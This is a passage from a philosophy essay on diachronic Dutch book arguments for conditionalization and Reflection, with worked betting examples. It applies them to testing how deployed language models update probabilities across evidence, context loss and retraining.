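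All of these routes also assume that the plan or disposition allows exactly one response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew imagines a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has struck one of four towns. Her credences are 60% for Panama City, 20% for Pensacola, 15% for Mobile and 5% for Biloxi. If she learns that it struck Florida, conditionalization gives Panama City 75% and Pensacola 25%. Her rule instead allows either 70% and 30% or 80% and 20%, and it has a similar pair of options for the other two towns, which are outside Florida. She never conditionalizes, yet no Dutch book exists against her, because her present credences are a weighted average of those she might adopt.

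By the same reasoning, the agent in the four-ticket example would be safe if it moved at random to either 0.7 or 0.9 on learning E, but not if it moved at random to either 0.5 or 0.7. Both of those values are below 0.8, so the bettor would know which side to take and could make at least 0.05 whatever happened. Pettigrew finds that, on one way of scoring random rules, the meteorologist should still expect to make worse decisions than if she conditionalized, but this argument is about average results, not sure loss.

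### The pieces of evidence must not overlap

Lewis also assumed that the agent will learn exactly one proposition from a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true. "E" and "not-E" form a partition, but the propositions an agent might learn from many real sources of evidence don't. In those cases, a bettor can exploit an agent because it conditionalizes.

Suppose that exactly one of three cases, a, b and c, is true, and the agent considers them equally likely. It will learn either "a or b" or "b or c", and nothing else. If b is true, it might learn either one. Whichever it learns, conditionalization raises its credence in b to

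(1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2.

The bettor can predict this rise, and so buys a ticket on b from the agent today for 1/3 and sells it back after the news for 1/2.

| | b is true | b is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on b, sold for 1/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 |
| Ticket on b, bought for 1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Total | −1/6 | −1/6 |

Gallow, who works out the general form of this kind of Dutch book, describes an experiment that would produce such evidence. An object in a room is either green or blue and either a cube or a sphere, but it isn't a blue cube. It could therefore be a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, which correspond to a, b and c. Visitors either see the object's colour in good light or feel its shape in the dark. A truthful friend who has been inside tells one visitor, "You will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical." Either way, this visitor's credence in a green sphere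 will rise to 1/2.

Another visitor hears that they will learn the colour, and a third that they will learn the shape. For these two the possible evidence does form a partition, so they can avoid Lewis's Dutch book only by conditionalizing. The second must therefore move to 1/2 on learning "green", and the third on learning "spherical". If the right response depends only on prior credences and on what one learns, the first visitor must respond in the same way, and so loses 1/6. Gallow concludes that one can't accept both this view of evidence and the premise that a rational agent is never open to a diachronic Dutch book. Conditionalization as usually stated assumes this view, so the argument can't support that form of it.

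One repair, from the philosopher Matthias Hild, is to conditionalize on having learned "green", and not just on the object's being green. Suppose a green sphere is equally likely to produce either piece of evidence. The credence that one will learn "green" is then 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and the credence that one will learn it from a green sphere is 1/6. The new credence in a green sphere is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, the same as before, so the bettor makes nothing. Gallow objects that agents don't always learn exactly what their evidence is, as when somebody glances at a distant clock with no markings. The repair is still good when an agent has a record of the evidence it received.

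Silence causes the same problem. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.5 in E may hear that E is true or may hear nothing, and it treats hearing nothing as no evidence. Its credence in E can rise to 1 or stay at 0.5, but it can't fall. The bettor buys a ticket on E from the agent for 0.5 and later sells it back at the agent's new price. The agent loses 0.5 if it hears the news and breaks even if it doesn't, so it risks a loss with no chance of a gain, though the loss isn't certain.

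### Evidence that Lewis's proof leaves out

In Lewis's set-up the agent becomes certain of E, but observation often makes a proposition only more likely. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the example of looking at a cloth by candlelight to see what colour it is. Jeffrey's rule keeps the agent's conditional credences fixed and weights them by its new credences in the members of the partition. For E and not-E, that gives

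P₂(A) = P₁(A given E) × P₂(E) + P₁(A given not-E) × P₂(not-E).

Suppose the agent's credence in A is 0.8 given E and 0.3 given not-E, and a glimpse raises its credence in E from 0.5 to 0.9. Its new credence in A should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75.

In 1980, Brad Armendt built a Dutch book against agents that plan to break this rule. Skyrms added another in 1987 and a converse theorem. In Skyrms's version, the agent first has the uncertain experience and then learns which member of the partition is true. Gallow notes that applying the result to an agent that has only the uncertain experience requires a further premise. The overlap problem also arises here. Vineberg adds that these Dutch books, like Lewis's, show a fault only in adopting a deviant rule beforehand.

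The ratio formula for conditional credence fails if E has a prior credence of 0, because it would divide by 0. This matters for quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature, because standard probability theory gives a probability of 0 to almost every exact value. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* proves both theorems for a more general rule that covers such cases. Lewis's proof also requires the evidence to be true. Rescorla's *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* extends the Dutch book theorem to agents that become certain of something false.

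Sentences that contain "if" may be an exception. In *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, McNamara and Zhang consider a fair die and the sentence "If the die landed on 1, 2 or 3, it landed on 2". Most people would at first give this sentence a credence of 1/3. If they then learned that the die landed on an even number, they would become certain of the sentence, since 2 is the only even number among the three. Conditionalization allows a credence of at most (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. Lewis's proof treats a plan to bet later on such a sentence as equivalent to a pair of bets today, and McNamara and Zhang argue that a reasonable person can deny this. They prove a theorem for a different rule, which agrees with ordinary conditionalization for sentences without conditionals. Plain factual propositions are therefore better for testing a system against Lewis's book.

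### Plans and evidence in a trained model

A language model computes its output from its input and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. As long as the weights and settings stay the same, they determine how likely the model is to give each possible reply to each input. The model may never have adopted a plan, but it has what Pettigrew calls a disposition to update, and the Dutch book works against dispositions too. So a model with fixed weights can't use van Fraassen's escape, which is to have no rule. A bettor with a copy of the model can also find out the rule easily, by giving the model the message "E is true" before knowing whether E is true and seeing whether it answers 0.6.

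A model that samples its replies at random may give different answers on different runs. It is then in the meteorologist's position, and whether the bettor has a guaranteed profit depends on whether its answers fall on both sides of 0.8. Different wordings of one message can have a similar effect. Suppose the model answers 0.6 to one wording and 0.9 to another. The bettor has no guaranteed profit if chance decides which wording the model receives, but a bettor who writes the message can always choose the wording that gets 0.6.

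The model's evidence is harder to identify. When a user types "E is true", the model receives a message that may be false. Suppose the model's credence in A is 0.8 given E and 0.3 given not-E, and the message raises its credence in E only from 0.5 to 0.6. If the message bears on A only through E, the model's credence in A should become 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6, the same answer that looked like a violation. A tester using the four-ticket book must therefore also find out the model's credence in E after the message. With these conditional credences, an answer of 0.6 for A is correct only if the credence in E is now 0.6. If the credence in E has risen to 0.9, the answer should be 0.75, and if it has risen to 1, the answer should be 0.8.

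When the whole message is treated as the evidence, messages never overlap, because an input can't be two different texts at once, but the propositions in them can. Suppose a model gives a, b and c a probability of 1/3 each, and a tool will report either "a or b" or "b or c". If the model takes each report at face value, its probability for b will rise to 1/2 whichever report arrives, and it can lose 1/6 on a bet that pays 1 if b is true. A model can also lose if it ignores what it means when a search finds nothing. To build a fair test, one should first list every message that could have arrived, including no message, and say how the source chooses among them.

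A model may have no credence about which document it will read. Pettigrew's blog post covers agents like this, provided they respond to their evidence in a regular way. To avoid a sure loss, they must update as if they had started with some credences about the evidence and then conditionalized. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in A and will read one of two documents. If one would move it to 0.6 and the other to 0.9, it meets this condition, because credences of 2/3 and 1/3 in the two documents make the average 0.7. If the documents would move it to 0.5 and 0.6, no credences in them make the average 0.7. A bettor can then sell the model a ticket on A for 0.7 and buy it back for 0.6 or less, whichever document arrives.

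Further training changes the model's weights and therefore its response to every input. To guarantee a profit from bets placed before and after the training, a bettor would have to know beforehand how it will change the model's answers. The developers' procedure can serve as the updating plan if they have settled in advance how they will retrain the model on each possible set of new data. If they decide only after seeing the data, Lewis's bettor has no plan to exploit.

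## Check whether foreseeing the loss lets the system avoid it

An agent that knows its own updating plan and what the bettor will offer can work out, before buying anything, that it will lose 0.1 on the four tickets. Isaac Levi argued in "The Demons of Decision" (1987) that such an agent will decline the first bets and so avoid the loss. Maher made this point in "Diachronic Rationality" (1992) with a decision tree drawn for a related argument, and said that Lewis's argument for conditionalization fails for the same reason.

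Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that losing to somebody who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. An argument from exploitation therefore has to work against an agent that knows the whole set-up in advance, so defenders of Lewis can't reply that the agent might not see the loss coming.

### The tree, solved from the end backwards

In the running case, the agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.8 in A given E, and it plans to adopt a credence of 0.6 in A if it learns E. Today it either buys the bettor's three tickets, for 0.9 in total, or refuses them. It then learns whether E is true. If E is false, it has nothing more to decide. If E is true, the bettor offers it 0.6 for a ticket on A, and it either sells or declines. In Maher's version, the bettor makes no further offers if the agent refuses the first tickets, so that branch ends with a gain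 of 0.

The usual way to solve such a tree is backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and treating it as settled when working out the choice before it. Suppose the agent has bought the three tickets and E is true. If it sells, it is 0.1 down for certain. If it declines, it gains 0.3 if A is true and loses 0.7 if A is false. At its new credence of 0.6, that gamble is worth

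0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.1,

so the offer is exactly fair and the agent, which accepts fair offers, sells. Today it can foresee this. Buying the three tickets will cost it 0.1 if E is true, because of the sale, and 0.1 if E is false. Refusing costs nothing, so it refuses.

Refusing the tickets doesn't conflict with the agent's credences, even though each ticket is fair by those credences. Maher compares the agent to somebody with a credence of 0.5 in rain who turns down a bet at even odds because they would owe tax on any winnings and couldn't deduct losses. Once they count the tax, the odds are no longer even. The sale the agent expects to make later has the same effect as the tax.

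Maher also considers a bettor who may not come back. Suppose the bettor pays the agent an extra 0.01 for taking the three tickets, and let q be the chance that the bettor makes the last offer if E is true. Buying then has an expected value of 0.01 − 0.1q, so the agent buys if q is below 0.1. The agent may regret buying, but it has only taken a risk in return for a reward. Maher compares this to going for a walk, which isn't irrational even though his neighbour could shoot him whenever he walks past the house.

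### A bettor who comes back anyway

Skyrms replied in 1993 that Lewis's theorem contains no mistake, because its agent must honour the prices it posts and can't back out when a bettor reveals a strategy. But Skyrms also accepts a harder test, in which the bettor must disclose the strategy beforehand and the agent may analyse the whole decision tree before trading. He argues that the Dutch book still works, because Maher had no reason to assume that a bettor stops offering bets after a refusal. In Skyrms's strategy, the bettor offers to buy a ticket on A if E is true, whatever the agent did at the start.

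This changes the value of refusing. If E is true, the agent will sell a ticket on A for 0.6, since by then it will consider that price fair. By its present credences it is a bad trade, which loses 0.4 if A is true and gains 0.6 if A is false:

0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.2.

The agent's credence in E is 0.5, so refusing the first tickets is worth −0.1 today, the same as buying them. Paying the agent 0.01 to take the three tickets is then enough to make it prefer taking them.

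| | E and A are true | E is true, A is false | E is false | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy today, sell if E is true | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Refuse today, sell if E is true | −0.40 | +0.60 | 0 | −0.10 |

The agent foresees all of this and still chooses a certain loss of 0.09. In Skyrms's version, the bettor pays a small premium on every trade, which also gives the agent a positive reason to make the last sale. With a premium of 0.01 per trade, an agent that buys loses 0.06 if E is true and 0.07 if E is false, while refusing has an expected loss of 0.095.

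The second row of the table shows that the agent could avoid a sure loss by refusing, and might finish 0.6 ahead. It takes the sure loss because, by its own credences, the gamble of refusing is slightly worse. The expected loss of 0.1 comes entirely from the last sale. The first three tickets are fair by today's credences, so they don't add to that loss, but they spread it evenly over all the cases. Foresight doesn't help because the agent can't stop itself from selling later at 0.6.

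To answer the objection that the bettor's threat to come back might be empty, Skyrms supposes a bettor who starts with the agent's credences and conditionalizes. If E is true, this bettor values a ticket on A at 0.8 and expects to make 0.2 by buying it for 0.6, whether or not the agent bought anything before. The threat wouldn't be credible from a bettor with a credence of 0.5 in A given E, who would expect to lose 0.1 by returning.

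If the last offer goes only to agents that bought the first tickets, Skyrms's reply fails and Maher's solution stands. In many real cases, refusing will make the last offer less likely but still possible. Let q be the chance, if E is true, that the last offer comes to an agent that bought, and r the chance that it comes to one that refused. Buying is worth 0.01 − 0.1q and refusing is worth −0.1r, so the agent buys when q − r, the amount by which buying raises the chance of the last offer, is less than 0.1. Even if the agent buys, the loss is certain only if q is 1.

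### Does a foreseen loss show a fault?

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, calls a bettor who comes back regardless "persistent", and shows that such a bettor can exploit an agent even if the agent doesn't reason by backward induction. Backward induction assumes that the agent expects to choose rationally later, even after an irrational step. Rabinowicz's agent only has to believe that its choice today won't affect the last offer or its response to that offer. Buying today is then better by 0.01 whatever it does later, since buying is worth −0.09 and refusing −0.10 if it is going to sell, and buying is worth 0.01 and refusing 0 if it is going to decline. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) also drop the assumption about later rationality, in a money pump against people who avoid bets with unknown odds, like those who prefer yellow in the urn puzzle.

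Levi was not persuaded, and argued in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002) that the threat of exploitation over time doesn't establish conditionalization. According to Rabinowicz, Levi's reason was that the agent never picks an option when another available option is sure to do better. Someone who accepts a synchronic Dutch book does pick such an option, because they could have refused every bet. The agent in Skyrms's tree can't decide today to refuse everything, since it doesn't control what it will do at a credence of 0.6. It can only buy or refuse the first tickets, and buying is better. Levi regards its loss as a tax on its way of updating, and doesn't think it is irrational to be open to a tax.

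Rabinowicz answers that we can give the agent the power to settle the whole sequence today and suppose that it never uses that power. The diachronic book then has the same structure as the synchronic one. He finds that both books exploit only an agent that decides on offers one at a time, and concludes that if an agent wants to decide that way, it had better obey the rules that Dutch books support. This is weaker than the conclusion Lewis's defenders wanted, but I think the betting argument can't support a stronger one. It is still relevant to software, which often has to answer each request separately.

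Brad Armendt's 1992 paper "Dutch Strategies for Diachronic Rules: When Believers See the Sure Loss Coming" examines the charge that agents who know the argument can use that knowledge to escape the loss while still breaking the rule. His account of "divided-mind" inconsistency, published the following year, suggests an answer that doesn't require a persistent bettor. The agent in the running example can turn down the tickets and still price the same bet on A in two ways.

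Vineberg agrees that a plan of this kind contains a tension, but thinks a breach of the probability axioms is closer to an ordinary inconsistency. An agent that breaks the axioms has conflicting evaluations at one time, while the agent in the running example has one evaluation today and expects to have another later. So on Armendt's reading, foreseeing the loss does not defeat the argument, but it is still an open question whether expecting to change one's evaluation is a fault.

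### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute agents

Everything so far concerns a sophisticated agent, one that predicts its later choices and takes them as given. A myopic agent considers only the present offer. A resolute agent compares whole plans by its present credences, picks the best and sticks to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book.

The resolute agent's best plan is to buy the three tickets and turn down the offer of 0.6. By its present credences, the tickets are fairly priced and the payment of 0.01 is pure gain, but the sale would cost it 0.1 on average. The three agents behave as follows if E is true.

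| | Last offer goes only to buyers | Last offer comes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Buys, sells, loses 0.09 | Buys, sells, loses 0.09 |
| Sophisticated | Refuses, ends at 0 | Buys, sells, loses 0.09 |
| Resolute | Buys, declines to sell; worth +0.01 at the start | Buys, declines to sell; worth +0.01 at the start |

The resolute agent loses 0.69 if E is true and A is false, and 0.09 if E is false. But it gains 0.31 if both are true, so it faces no sure loss.

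Gustafsson distinguishes myopic agents from naive ones, which choose the best plan without considering whether they will follow it. A naive agent would make the same plan as the resolute agent and buy the tickets, but would then sell if the last offer was even slightly above 0.6. It would therefore make the same trades as the myopic agent.

### Acting like a Bayesian without believing like one

The resolute agent acts as if it had conditionalized. Suppose it decides today how to respond if E is true and somebody offers x for a ticket on A. By its present credences, selling adds

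0.5 × (x − 0.8)

to the value of its plan. It therefore plans to sell only for more than 0.8, which is also the price that an agent that had conditionalized would want. The same reasoning covers other choices the agent can plan for. The value of a plan is an average over the possible evidence, and the agent values each planned act by its present credences conditional on that evidence. The best plan therefore tells it to do what a conditionalizer would do in each case.

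This supports only the part of the conclusion about behaviour. After learning E, the agent has a credence of 0.6 in A but trades as though its credence were 0.8. Someone who defines a credence as a betting price could say that the agent's real credence is 0.8, so it has conditionalized. But Christensen separates belief from willingness to bet, and on that view the agent has updated by another rule and ignores the result when it trades.

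If an operator asks the agent how likely A is, it will answer 0.6, and an operator who relies on that answer may sell a ticket too cheaply. The agent will also fall back on 0.6 when it gets an offer that its plan didn't cover. Anyone who used its stated probabilities to predict its planned trades, or the reverse, would be misled.

A sophisticated agent that avoids the loss in Maher's tree by refusing to bet doesn't support even the behavioural half of the claim, because it would still sell a ticket on A for 0.6 in any other setting once it had learned E.

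Gustafsson doubts that resolute choice is a real escape, and asks how the agent keeps to its plan. He is writing about preferences between goods, but his objections apply here too. If the agent sticks to the plan by changing its attitudes, the original attitudes still look faulty. In the running case, an agent that raises its credence to 0.8 to follow the plan has conditionalized. If it instead makes itself unable to sell, it has used an option that wasn't in the original tree. If the last offer will come anyway, that option is worth 0.10 to the agent, because it raises the value of its position from −0.09 to +0.01. If the option costs more than that, the agent will do without it and take the sure loss.

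The agent might instead care about keeping to its plan for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it now. The agent in the running example planned not to sell at 0.6 because it valued the ticket at 0.8, but it no longer values the ticket at 0.8 once it has learned E. This is a strong objection to resolute choice as a rule of rationality, but it matters much less to an engineer, who can add the missing option and decide what it costs.

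### What decides the matter in a deployed system

A system can refuse the first tickets in Maher's tree only if it foresees that the last offer is coming, that this offer depends on the first purchase, and that it will find a price of 0.6 acceptable. A trading model that receives one offer per request lacks this information, so it behaves myopically however well it reasons. The developers could give it the schedule of offers, but it might still mispredict its own response. Rescorla argues in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that even rational agents can be mistaken about their own current credences, and later ones are presumably harder to know. A model that wrongly expected to conditionalize would buy the tickets, confident that it would turn down 0.6, and then sell at that price. An operator can predict the model's response more reliably by testing a copy of it, as a bettor would.

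Knowing about future offers includes knowing who will make them. On an open exchange, traders bid for tickets on A whether or not the system has bought anything, as in Skyrms's decision tree. A broker may instead make follow-up offers only to existing customers, as in Maher's tree. Refusing the first tickets is a good defence against such a broker but doesn't help on the exchange.

Being able to bind its later choices protects the system in both settings. An operator could place a standing order today that blocks any sale of a ticket on A for 0.8 or less if E turns out to be true. The system would then trade resolutely even if the model inside it still output 0.6. Without such a rule, someone must show that the model follows its own plans. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves that a resolute party to a contract can secure the gains from trade by planning to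 comply, but the proof assumes that the party treats its plan as binding. The paper adds that outside incentives may still be necessary in practice, because a party can benefit from planning a partial breach.

Developers often supply a system's memory of its earlier choices. In an experiment in *When Agents Lie* (2026), language models playing a strategic game first make a private plan and a public announcement. At the final stage, each model receives both "for reference" in its prompt and must choose its actual action. The model can remember its plan, but the prompt doesn't require it to follow that plan. If the prompt left the plan out, a fresh session could follow it only by reaching the same decision again.

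A record of past trades is less useful than a record of the plan. Seeing a list of its tickets gives the running agent no reason to decline the last offer, since by then it considers itself equally badly off whether it accepts or declines. The record would have to include the instruction not to sell for 0.8 or less, and the system would have to obey it. Having no memory at all helps a persistent bettor, because a session that can't see the first purchases will respond to the last offer in the same way whether or not they happened. This is one of the two conditions in Rabinowicz's argument.

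A tester can find out how a system chooses by running it through both trees, with the full schedule of offers in view and E true each time. The last offer should be 0.61, so that a system with a credence of 0.6 has a positive reason to sell. A system that refuses the first tickets only when the last offer depends on them is sophisticated. One that buys and sells in both trees is either myopic or naive, and asking for its plan before it learns E helps show which. One that buys in both trees but then turns down 0.61 has either followed a resolute plan or updated by Bayes' rule. The tester should then ask for its credence in A in a fresh session that includes the news about E but no plan or trades. An answer near 0.6 suggests resolute choice, and one near 0.8 suggests updating by Bayes' rule.

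## Check whether the change of belief is a fault at all

Lewis's argument counts against an updating plan only if a predictable loss over time is a sign of a fault. In "Belief and the Will" (1984), van Fraassen used the same kind of bets to argue for a second principle, called Reflection, which many philosophers think is false. Reflection says that one's credence in A, given that one will later have credence r in A, should be r:

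P₀(A, given that P₁(A) = r) = r.

An agent that obeys Reflection treats its later self as an expert. If it knows it will have a credence of 0.9 in A tomorrow, its credence in A is 0.9 today. If it doesn't know, its credence today is the average of the credences it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This is sensible for somebody waiting for the result of a reliable test, but it is a serious mistake for somebody who expects to forget something or lose their judgment.

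### A forgotten dinner and a drug

The philosopher William Talbott gave the best-known counterexample in 1991. A woman ate spaghetti last night and has a credence of 0.99 that she did. In a year she will probably have forgotten the meal and will remember only that she eats spaghetti one night in ten, so her credence will be 0.1.

Suppose she thinks it 0.9 likely that she will forget. Under Reflection, her credence in the spaghetti, given that she forgets, should be 0.1. Her credence today could then be at most

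0.1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.19.

To satisfy Reflection, she would have to doubt that she ate a meal she clearly remembers, because her memory of it will fade. She could avoid this by becoming certain that she won't forget, but she would have to ignore good evidence about her memory. The reasonable course is to keep the 0.99 and violate Reflection.

A bettor can nevertheless make a Dutch book against her. It is Lewis's book with "she forgets" in place of E.

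| | She forgets; it was spaghetti | She forgets; it wasn't | She remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "spaghetti, and she forgets", bought for 0.891 | +0.109 | −0.891 | −0.891 |
| Refund ticket, pays 0.99 if she remembers, bought for 0.099 | −0.099 | −0.099 | +0.891 |
| Ticket that pays 0.89 if she forgets, bought for 0.801 | +0.089 | +0.089 | −0.801 |
| Ticket on spaghetti, sold in a year for 0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 | no trade |
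| Total | −0.801 | −0.801 | −0.801 |

She loses 0.801 even if her memory turns out to be perfect, because she paid for a ticket on forgetting.

Christensen's example in "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991) involves no forgetting. A man has taken a drug, LSQ, that will make him 99% confident that he can fly by flapping his arms. Reflection implies that he should already be nearly certain he can fly. But the drug doesn't enable him to fly, so the belief it will cause is no evidence that he can.

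Critics also cited Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would rob him of his judgment. Van Fraassen (1995) answered these examples without a Dutch book. According to Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009), he argued that conditionalization entails Reflection, but Jonathan Weisberg found in 2007 that van Fraassen had confused the opinions an agent might actually reach with those it thinks it might reach. For example, an agent that will in fact always conditionalize can still suspect that it won't.

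### Christensen's two people

Christensen concluded that a Dutch book made of bets at different times doesn't reveal a bad inconsistency. Any two people who disagree can lose money jointly. If one diner has a credence of 0.99 that the couple at the next table ordered spaghetti and another has 0.1, a bettor can buy a ticket from the second for 0.1, sell it to the first for 0.99 and keep 0.89. Neither diner has done anything wrong, since nobody has to agree with a stranger. In Christensen's view, one person's beliefs at different times don't have to agree either.

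Christensen is right that having different credences on Monday and Tuesday is not in itself a fault, since otherwise nobody could learn. Briggs objects that people need more agreement with their later selves than with strangers, because they have to reason and plan over time. Conditionalization allows people to change their minds but forbids policies for doing so that make no sense given what they believe now. Vineberg adds that Christensen's answer would also imply that someone who plans to violate conditionalization is not at fault.

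I think the difference between planning and predicting explains most of the disagreement. The agent in the four-ticket example plans to respond to E with a credence of 0.6, and it could adopt a better plan today. The woman who expects to forget her dinner is predicting how her memory will behave, and changing her prediction wouldn't improve her memory.

Vineberg reports that Pettigrew proposed something similar in 2020. Reflection concerns an agent's credences at one time, but the bets span two times, so Pettigrew thinks they expose a departure from conditionalization in the agent's updating rule, if the agent has one, and are no argument against violating Reflection. Vineberg replies that the bettor wins whatever credences the agent ends up with. In the last column of the table, for example, the woman keeps her credence of 0.99 and still loses.

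### What the bettor has to know

In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock suggested considering what the bettor knows. A bettor who exploits incoherent credences needs to know only what those credences are. But exploiting the woman who forgets may require information that she no longer has, and losing to someone better informed doesn't show that she is at fault.

Hitchcock was writing about a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Suppose her credence in heads is 1/2 whenever she wakes. On Sunday she pays 0.75 for a ticket that pays 1.5 on tails, and at each waking she pays 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads.

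| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket on tails | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Monday's ticket on heads | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tuesday's ticket on heads | no trade | −0.5 |
| Total | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A bettor who sleeps and wakes along with Beauty, and knows no more than she does, can carry this out. There is also a Dutch book against a Beauty who switches to 1/3, but that bettor has to know which day it is. Hitchcock concluded that she should switch to 1/3. Vineberg objects that the loss depends on more than Beauty's beliefs, because the coin toss also determines how many bets she gets.

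Hitchcock's condition handles the dinner case but not the drug case, because LSQ leaves the man's memory intact and the bettor needs no information that he lacks. The condition also misses some inconsistent beliefs. As Vineberg notes, a bettor may need to know a complicated logical truth to exploit somebody who has overlooked it, but that person's beliefs are inconsistent whether or not anybody knows that truth.

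### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs distinguishes believing both P and not-P, which is incoherent, from believing that you hold both beliefs, which is only self-doubt and may be justified.

To tell which of these a Dutch book reveals, Briggs keeps the bets fixed and works out how they would turn out if the agent's beliefs were different. If the woman remembers her dinner, she makes only the first three trades and loses 0.801. Now suppose she forgets, but with only those same three trades in place. If she did eat spaghetti, they gain her 0.109 − 0.099 + 0.089 = 0.099. The bets don't lose in every imagined case, so Briggs classifies her as self-doubting.

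The same reasoning would seem to show that the agent in Lewis's Dutch book is not at fault. If E is false, the agent makes three trades and loses 0.1, but those trades would gain 0.3 if E and A were both true. Briggs rules out this defense by assuming that the agent can't be mistaken about its evidence, and that whatever it learns is true in every imagined case. If it has learned that E is false, cases in which E is true don't count, and the trades lose in all the others.

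*Diachronic Dutch Books*, a draft of a 2012 paper by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, uses this assumption to argue against the test. Suppose that in a year the woman will know whether her credence is 0.1, perhaps because somebody offers her a bet on the old dinner and she notices her own answer. That knowledge is then part of her evidence, so if she remembers, the imagined case in which she forgets no longer counts. The bets lose in every remaining case, so the test classifies her as incoherent. But she was coherent before, and knowing more about her own credence can't have made her incoherent.

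Briggs accepted this result in correspondence that Mahtani quotes, reasoning that a coherent agent must be certain that it will conditionalize. Mahtani also objects that this standard is too high. Someone watching a game of chess might hear from a very reliable master that one player can force checkmate in two moves. She knows the rules, works quickly through the moves and correctly identifies the player. She is confident in her reasoning but not quite certain of it, and it would be unreasonable to call her incoherent for that. The published version, *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012), concludes that philosophers should reject all such arguments, including the one for conditionalization.

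Mahtani's objections defeat the test, but they leave Briggs's advice about trusting one's later beliefs intact. An agent should obey Reflection if it is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. Otherwise it should correct for the error it expects:

P₀(A, given that P₁(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the average amount by which the agent expects r to be too high. Briggs applies this to an example of Maher's about a magician, Persi, who will report how a fair coin landed. You are 90% certain that he knows, and otherwise he is guessing, but he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely. If he reports heads, the probability that he is right is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. D is therefore 0.05, and your credence in heads today, given that you will become certain of it, should be 0.95 and not 1.

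### Mahtani's alternative

In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani applies a standard from ordinary logic to bets. Somebody who believes that all pencils are fish is wrong but consistent, because the sentence would be true if its words had other meanings. If they also believe that there is a pencil that isn't a fish, they are inconsistent, because the two beliefs can't both be true whatever "pencil" and "fish" mean. Likewise, on Mahtani's account, an agent is incoherent only if it would accept bets that lose money under every interpretation of the sentences in them.

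Two characters, Delia and Fred, show the effect. Delia has a credence of 0.7 that kebabs are healthy, and a credence of 0.2 that by 10 p.m. drink will have raised it to 0.9. Fred, a science student, has a credence of 0.7 in his hypothesis given a positive result, which he considers 0.2 likely, but if he gets one he will become overexcited and move to 0.9. A bettor can take

(0.9 − 0.7) × 0.2 = 0.04

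from each of them, in pounds.

One of Delia's bets is conditional on the sentence "Delia's credence at 10 p.m. is 0.9" being true, but the bettor looks at her actual credence to decide whether to offer the last bet. If "credence" meant half of a credence, the sentence would be false even though her actual credence was 0.9. The conditional bet would lapse, the last bet would go ahead, and Delia could finish £0.06 ahead. Fred's bets mention only the result and the hypothesis. His conditional bet and last bet depend on the same sentence, so he loses £0.04 under every interpretation.

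So the criterion rules out the Dutch book for Reflection but not Lewis's book for conditionalization, at least for agents like Fred. Mahtani still doesn't endorse conditionalization, because under the usual rule forgetting is also a fault. Someone who is certain what they are having for dinner tonight, and learns nothing relevant for a year, should still be certain of it a year later. Mahtani considers an amended rule that applies only when an agent has gained E and kept all its earlier evidence. Which rule the argument supports depends on whether the bettor may know how the agent would respond to E after losing other evidence, and Mahtani leaves that open.

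Joel Pust argued in 2021 that Mahtani takes too narrow a view of logical form. On the view he finds more plausible, Delia would also lose under every interpretation. In 2013, Simon Huttegger had treated Reflection as an ideal of consistency that people may reasonably fall short of in bad circumstances. Vineberg doubts that classifying the books matters much if credences are guides to action, since credences that lead to a sure loss are to some extent bad guides. I think Vineberg is right about the loss, but the woman can't reduce it by changing what she believes about last night's dinner, and would need a diary to do so.

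### Whose beliefs changed in a trained model

Before treating a change in a model's answers as a fault, a tester has to decide whether both answers belong to one agent that should have kept them consistent.

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software may drop the oldest messages. Suppose a user's first message says that dinner was spaghetti, and the model gives this a probability of 0.99. After the message is dropped, the model gives it 0.1. The model has lost evidence, as Talbott's diner did, so 0.1 may be the right probability given the remaining text, even though it is natural to count this as one agent because the same model is working on the same task for the same user. If the software had kept a note that the user ate spaghetti, an answer of 0.1 would be a fault. If it had kept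 only the model's earlier answer of 0.99, the model should usually defer to that answer, because it had better evidence when it gave it. Testers should therefore record exactly what text the model had each time it answered.

Further training is harder to classify. Briggs describes a similar case, in which an agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university where the professors think people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects that studying there would lead to a credence of 0.9 in God's existence. If the university would teach the agnostic to notice a new kind of evidence, the agnostic should trust that later credence. If it would only ruin the agnostic's judgment, the agnostic should not trust the credence at all, and if it would do some of each, the agnostic should trust it partially. Training on accurate reports about A resembles the useful education. Training that rewards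 a model for sounding certain resembles the drug, because it may raise the model's stated probability for A without supplying any evidence about A.

The change doesn't show in either case that the old model had a bad updating plan, because developers chose the training. Unless the developers chose their retraining procedure in advance, the old and new versions are more like Christensen's two people than like one person who broke a plan.

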